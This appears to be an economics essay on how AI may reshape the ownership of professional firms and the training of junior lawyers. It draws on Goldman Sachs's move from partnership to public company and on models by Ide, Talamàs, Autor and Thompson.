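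Goldman's partners had other reasons to sell. CNN Money's *Goldman shelves IPO* (1998) reports that its 190 partners stood to gain an average of $100 million each before a fall in the market delayed the sale. Levin and Tadelis point out that partners near retirement may want to sell even when their younger colleagues would lose by it. The partners' capital was also unreliable. According to Goldman Sachs, an unusually large number of partners retired after heavy trading losses in 1994 and withdrew their capital. The firm's history of the sale reports that its prospectus gave three reasons for going public: permanent capital, share ownership for employees and the ability to pay for acquisitions in shares.

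A need for capital did not by itself force the firm to give up its partnership. Seven insurance companies had contributed $225 million for a non-voting stake in 1989, Goldman Sachs reports, and the Japanese bank Sumitomo had invested $500 million when the partners' own capital was only about $1 billion. The partners' wish to cash out cannot be the whole explanation either, because the firm had considered going public in 1971 and 1986 and decided against it. A sale had become more attractive by 1998, plausibly because of technology that rewarded scale, the high share prices of the late 1990s, or both.

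After the sale, the partners' collective stake fell from about 60% to roughly 5%, according to Breakingviews' *Goldman's partnership is too much of a good thing* (2023). The Independent reported that 540 managing directors had replaced 221 partners. Levin and Tadelis would predict this from a company, though becoming a managing director was never the same reward as becoming a partner.

Part of the old business moved to small firms. Bruce Wasserstein and Joseph Perella left First Boston in 1988 to found an advisory bank, and Evercore and Greenhill followed in the 1990s. These boutiques sold advice without the conflicts of interest that come with trading, and they needed little capital. Evercore and Greenhill later also sold shares to the public, so a small advisory firm does not have to remain a partnership.

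### Whether AI repeats this in law

AI, like Wall Street's computers, turns skill into something a firm can buy. James O'Dowd, a recruiter writing for Bloomberg Government, argues that professional firms increasingly build their expertise into code and sell it by subscription, for example to monitor a client's compliance with regulations. This is his opinion and he gives no figures, but some law firms are investing as if they agree.

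LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reports that the law firm Cooley has set up a subsidiary, Cooley AI, and was recruiting for 14 technology posts in September 2026. Covington & Burling, Cravath, Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins were also hiring technology staff. LawFuel puts Kirkland's investment in AI at $500 million but doesn't say over how many years. That is about a quarter of what Simpson Thacher's equity partners together earned in 2025, so the richest partnerships could pay for this out of profits. For a firm with 100 partners who each make $960,000, the same sum would equal more than five years of profits.

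Most firms can rent AI instead. In October 2026, Microsoft became the fourth AI giant in five months to offer tools for legal work (Ambrogi 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant*). Firms worry about the price of legal AI, according to Law360's *As Law Firms Race To Adopt AI, Cost Concerns Grow*. But the leading model on Harvey's benchmark cost $10.55 per task. At that rate, 100,000 tasks would cost about $1.1 million, which is less than the cost of three associates at $450,000 each. Legal software companies charge more than it costs to run a model, but a firm can pay them over time from its fees.

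The comparison with banks is weakest on capital. By the 1980s computers were cheap, and the banks needed money mainly to back the trades and other risks that computers helped them price. A law firm that sells advice takes few such risks. It would need more capital if it began to guarantee its AI's work, for instance by promising to cover any loss from a clause its contract review missed. A business built on such guarantees is a long way off while law firms still sell most of their work by the hour.

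Even heavy spending on AI need not end partnerships if the cost is fixed. In Levin and Tadelis's model, a higher fixed cost leads partners to admit more people to share it, which corrects their tendency to admit too few. If fixed costs in the example rise from $50 million to $60 million, the partnership does better than a company as long as the chance that clients see quality is no more than 70%, rather than 65%. This assumes the partners can fund the spending.

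Law firms seem likely to stay partnerships for some years. They are very profitable, they can rent tools they cannot build, and most American states do not let non-lawyers own them. Arizona dropped its ban in 2021, and a 2007 law opened firms in England and Wales to outside owners. The legal scholar Larry Ribstein argued that such bans stop lawyers from finding better ways to organise. Henderson suspects that Ribstein overestimated the need to change the rules, because other companies can take over legal work without owning a law firm. Microsoft, for example, can now sell contract review directly to a law firm's clients.

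Ribstein also predicted in 2009 that large law firms would decline because their partners had stopped investing in a shared reputation. He thought partners were neglecting junior lawyers and cultivating clients they could take elsewhere. Profits per equity partner in the Am Law 100 have more than doubled since 2011, so he has been wrong about the firms' profits so far. He may still have been right about the neglect, which would be slow to affect profits.

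### Outside owners and firms built around AI

Outside investors have gone further in accounting. American rules require accountants to hold most of any firm that signs audits, but investors can buy the tax and consulting business as a separate company. The private-equity firm New Mountain Capital bought a majority of Grant Thornton's American tax and consulting business in 2024. The deal shows that accounting partners will sell, but it is weak evidence that AI is driving the change, because AI could do much less professional work then. Consulting firms have no equivalent ownership rule.

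New firms can choose their owners from the start. Nichols (2026), in *Why an ex-Cohere leader doesn't want you to call his new law*, reports that Blackletter, a company run by a former leader at the Canadian AI developer Cohere, has raised $6 million to build a law firm on its own AI. That would pay about 13 associates for a year at $450,000 each. Blackletter is too new to show whether such a firm can win large clients or needs any juniors, but it suggests a new firm can start with little capital.

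### Who would train juniors

A company with outside shareholders can afford to train people at a loss, but none of its owners personally needs a successor. It will train juniors only if it can keep enough of them afterwards. Granting shares that employees forfeit if they leave early would help. Building its own AI would also help, because skill in using it is worth less elsewhere, and in Becker's theory firms pay for training that is useful only to them. A firm that rents the same tools as its rivals does not have this advantage.

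Shares also make it easier to hire people trained elsewhere. Soon after Goldman went public, its senior bankers told The Independent that being able to offer stock helped them attract people from other banks, and the firm had just recruited from Deutsche and Schroders. Private-equity owners have even less reason to wait for a graduate to become a senior, because they often aim to sell within about five years. Like retiring partners, they gain from training only if the buyer pays for it.

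Small partnerships that rent AI would give each partner a stronger reason to mentor, but they would have few openings. A firm with ten partners who each serve for 25 years needs one successor every two and a half years. It could train that person well or hire someone from a larger firm. The first boutique banks could hire from larger firms because their founders and recruits had learned the business elsewhere. If small firms replaced many of the large ones, somebody else would have to do that early training. *Where human expertise ends up* discusses this problem.

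## Where human expertise ends up

A small firm that hires its next partner from a larger one depends on the larger firm's training. If large firms hire fewer juniors, graduates may still find jobs, but fewer of them will start their careers working with the best people in the profession. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Enrique Ide argues that this could slow the growth of expertise even if every graduate finds work.

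### Learning from weaker mentors

People in Ide's model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and novices inherit the skill of their mentors. An expert's work consists of *N* routine tasks. Machines can do *I* of them, and she hires *N* − *I* novices for the rest. Every generation is the same size, so all novices have jobs when

1 = (*N* − *I*) × [1 − *F*(*a*)]

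where *a* is the skill of the weakest expert who still takes on novices and *F*(*a*) is the share of experts below that level.

Suppose each expert needs four novices, so the top quarter of experts trains the whole next generation. If AI cuts the number to two, the top half trains it instead. Every novice still has a job, but half of them now learn from experts who were not good enough to train anyone before.

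Output rises at first, because AI does the automated tasks better than novices did and because twice as many experts now have the staff they need. Growth then slows. In the long run, output grows each generation by a factor of

(*N* − *I*)^θ

where θ is between zero and one and is higher when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. If θ is 0.5, output used to double every generation and now grows by only 41%. The table applies Ide's formulas to this example, assuming that AI is 20% more productive than a novice and ignoring what the AI costs.

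| Generations after AI arrives | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 104% higher |
| 1 | 44% higher |
| 2 | 2% higher |
| 3 | 28% lower |

Novices would pay to keep their places with the best experts if they could, but, as in Garicano and Rayo's model, they can offer only their labour, which AI has made less valuable. The best experts therefore automate too much, because they ignore much of what the training they provide would be worth to the next generation. If society gives enough weight to future generations, it would be better off without the new technology. Ide suggests that novices' inability to pay also helps explain why places at top firms are so scarce. McKinsey accepts about 0.6% of applicants and Boston Consulting Group about 1%, though both firms also screen for ability.

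If AI saves experts' time, it can instead increase the number of novices each expert trains. Suppose a partner needs two novices per matter instead of four, but can now run three matters at once instead of one. She takes on six novices instead of four, and the top sixth of experts can train everyone. This is unlikely if AI is only slightly better than a novice, or if the tasks that people still do take up most of the partner's supervision time. Automating tasks that taught novices nothing does no harm, and a partner with fewer novices may teach each of them better.

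Law firms do not yet show the pattern that worries Ide. Associates worked a record number of hours per equity-partner hour in late 2025, so the average partner was not using less junior time. In Ide's model, each novice has one mentor for life, but many associates change firms within five years and can learn from a better mentor later.

First jobs seem to have lasting effects, however. Ide cites Oyer's finding that economists who graduated into a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. Arellano-Bover found that young people in Spain whose first employer was large went on to earn more, partly because they seem to have learned more there.

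### Which experts gain

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) ask whose pay rises when AI can use tacit knowledge. They divide people into workers, who take on problems, and solvers, who help when workers get stuck, much as partners help associates. Autonomous AI can do either job, while non-autonomous AI can only give advice.

Autonomous AI with a junior's knowledge gives the best solvers a cheap workforce. These solvers switch to supervising AI, and their pay rises. The people who remain workers get help from weaker solvers, so juniors lose contact with the best seniors, as in Ide's later model. Non-autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their work. Autonomous AI leads to higher total output but also to more inequality.

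Many experiments in which AI helped weaker performers most, such as the early trials with consultants, tested AI as an adviser, so they are a poor guide to AI agents that write a due diligence report from start to finish. Ide and Talamàs cite research by Beane and Anthony, who found that junior investment bankers became more distant from senior ones as AI took over their tasks. They also cite a 2022 survey in which merger lawyers reported that AI had freed juniors for client contact and legal analysis. Both effects fit the model, but Ide and Talamàs call this evidence anecdotal.

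Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise*, argue that AI's effect on a job depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the simple ones, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and their pay rises. If it removes the expert ones, more people can do the job and pay falls. They tested this on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, measuring expertise by how rare and specialised the words in task descriptions were.

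| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62m | 1.11m | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54m | 1.48m | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks kept the harder problem-solving, while inventory clerks were left mostly with counting and stocking. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson found that, across all the occupations, inflation-adjusted wages rose by 18% when the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation. Occupations that lost tasks also lost jobs, regardless of how the expertise they required changed.

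The same task can be simple for one person and require expertise from another. Writing basic code is a chore for a senior engineer but the main skill of a junior one, so Autor and Thompson expect AI to raise senior pay and lower junior pay, while possibly bringing more people into junior jobs. Contract review is similar, since it is routine for a partner but a main skill for an associate.

The evidence on young workers does not fit the junior half of this prediction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer jobs for them and little change in their base pay. Juniors may have lost so many tasks that employers need fewer juniors. Law also has strict entry rules, so people without a licence cannot become associates however easy the work becomes.

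### Where experts and graduates have gone

**Senior partners.** The best-paid partners have gained the most so far. Profits at the largest American firms rose strongly in 2025, while the number of equity partners sharing them grew slowly. Ide and Talamàs would expect this from autonomous AI, though busy deal markets explain much of it. Expertise held by a few partners leaves the firm when they retire, unless they have trained somebody.

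**Smaller firms.** Ide cites press reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but notes that research on AI and junior hiring has not tracked where displaced juniors go. Figures for new American lawyers show at most a small shift. FindLaw reports that firms with more than 500 lawyers provided 33.2% of the law firm jobs taken by the class of 2025, down from 34.2% a year earlier. The number of jobs at firms of that size also fell, for the first time since the class of 2014.

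If the largest firms had kept their share, they would have hired only about 200 more graduates. Smaller firms also hired about 3% fewer people than the year before, though the graduating class shrank by more than that. The jump in midsize firms' graduate hiring that SurePoint found is stronger evidence of a shift, at least towards the middle of the market. The smallest firms' share had already been falling, and those with up to ten lawyers provided their lowest share of jobs in 35 years for the class of 2024 (NALP, 2025).

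Graduates of one leading law school, however, became more likely to join large firms. NYU Law's *Employment Data for Recent Graduates* shows that, among graduates who joined law firms, the share at firms with more than 500 lawyers rose from 82.4% for the class of 2023 to 87.8% for the class of 2025. The share of all graduates joining law firms also rose, while fewer went into government and public-interest work. If large firms are turning graduates away, they are probably turning away those from less prestigious schools, as Hosseini and Lichtinger's results for mid-ranked universities would suggest. The best-placed graduates would then still learn from leading partners, while others would lose that chance.

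Hiring figures for graduates in general are a poor measure of professional training. Bowen (2026), in *Nearly a Million New Grads Will Be Hired by Small Businesses*, estimates that small American businesses will hire 974,000 new graduates in the 2026 season, up from 962,000 in 2025 but far below the 2021 peak of 1.33 million. Hiring is shrinking in some of the most common entry-level jobs of 2022, including financial analyst and software engineer. Fortune (2026) contrasts the small firms' hiring with large companies that are withdrawing entry-level advertisements. But MBTmag's *Why Small Businesses Aren't Planning to Hire Many Recent Graduates* reports a survey in which small businesses were 30% more likely than larger employers to say they would not hire any graduates in 2026. Even if small businesses do hire more graduates, a job such as service technician does not train them to become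 partners in a professional firm.

Clients' legal departments have hired lawyers away from firms for years, but they seem to train few beginners. Only 0.7% of NYU's employed 2025 law graduates went into business and industry, down from 1.9% two years earlier. NYU is only one elite school, but the figure suggests that legal departments mostly hire lawyers who were trained at law firms' expense. If firms trained fewer people, companies would have to start training beginners themselves or compete for fewer experienced lawyers.

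Some expertise moves to AI companies without the expert changing jobs. For example, professionals write test tasks for Mercor, and developers can use what they learn from those tasks to improve a tool that every firm can rent. One lawyer's knowledge can then reach far more clients than she could advise herself.

Human expertise may not reach the next generation of lawyers. Autor and Thompson note that AI can learn tacit knowledge from examples but can seldom explain it to people. They also cite a study in which AI helped junior customer-service staff become skilled faster, so people do gain some of what AI learns. The staff in that study had short conversations with customers, in which a junior quickly finds out whether her answer worked.

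### If AI matches senior judgement

Nearly every argument about broken career ladders assumes that senior judgement stays scarce. Ide and Talamàs's model can show how experts' pay changes as AI catches up with them. The table uses one of their examples, in which people's ability is spread evenly from solving no problems to solving all of them, and helping with a problem takes half as long as working on one. Pay of 1.00 equals the output of someone who works alone and solves every problem.

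| Problems AI can solve | Pay of an expert who can solve 95% | Pay of an expert who can solve all |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.31 | 1.58 |
| 42.5% | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| 85% | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The 95% expert gains from weak AI but is worse off well before AI can do everything. The best expert keeps her whole gain until AI matches her ability, because as AI improves, she gets fewer problems from each AI agent but can supervise more agents, and the two effects cancel out. When AI does match her, her pay halves.

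Continued demand for top experts depends on an unlimited supply of work. When AI can solve 99% of problems, an expert who handles the rest needs 200 agents to fill her time, and few partners have enough clients for that. With limited work, firms would need fewer top experts long before AI matched them. Ide and Talamàs consider a case with more computing power than work for it, in which everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

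When AI improves at tasks that people do better, it does not always lower their pay. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) considers an AI that tries each problem first and passes on the ones it cannot solve. Suppose it passes 100 problems to a partner, who can solve 40 of them. A better AI then solves 30 of the 100, including 10 that she could have solved and 20 that she could not. She can solve 30 of the remaining 70, so her success rate rises from 40% to 43% and her time is worth more. If the AI had instead solved 20 that she could have solved and 10 that she could not, her success rate would have fallen to 29%.

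She benefits only if there are some problems that she and the AI can't solve even by combining what they know. If she can always build on the AI's partial work, any problem it learns to solve alone is one they could already solve together, and her pay falls. Lawyers often can build on a partial draft, so legal practice may be closer to this less favourable case.

If AI did match senior judgement, a shortage of future partners would matter much less to clients, because they could get the advice from AI. The people who had spent a decade training for partnership would bear the loss. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. A lawyer who joins a firm in 2026 and makes partner would receive most of the reward in those later years.

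If graduates expect AI to make senior judgement lose its value by 2040, fewer will accept years of junior work to acquire it, and firms will have less reason to teach them. If AI then improved more slowly than expected, the profession would be short of experts. Rising law school enrolment suggests that students do not yet expect senior judgement to lose its value.

### What would still need a person

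Some work would still need a person even if AI's advice were as good as a partner's. Courts and regulators want somebody they can hold responsible, and clients may want an adviser who knows them and has something to lose. Somebody also has to decide what the client is trying to achieve. A company that has been sued may care more about its relationship with a supplier than about winning. Autor and Thompson think human values and judgement about such aims could become more important as AI spreads.

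Coordination skills may also stay valuable longer than technical skills. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) simulates teams of people and AI in which AI becomes steadily more competent but no better at coordinating. People whose strength is doing the work lose their jobs, while good coordinators stay employed in teams of AI agents, where they earn more than they could elsewhere. But both groups' wages fall along the way. A partner who divides the work on a merger among specialists and keeps the client informed is partly a coordinator, so she might keep her job but earn less. The result depends on AI not learning to coordinate, which may not hold, since AI agents already work in large teams.

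These roles would probably employ far fewer people than law firms do now, and not all of them would require a decade of training. A lawyer could accept legal responsibility for an AI's advice without understanding it, much as an insurer covers a building it could not have designed. If clients or courts insist that she understand the advice well enough to reject it, she will still need to learn how to practise law. Her firm would then have to pay to train her solely to check the AI, since the AI could do all the work that junior lawyers used to learn from.
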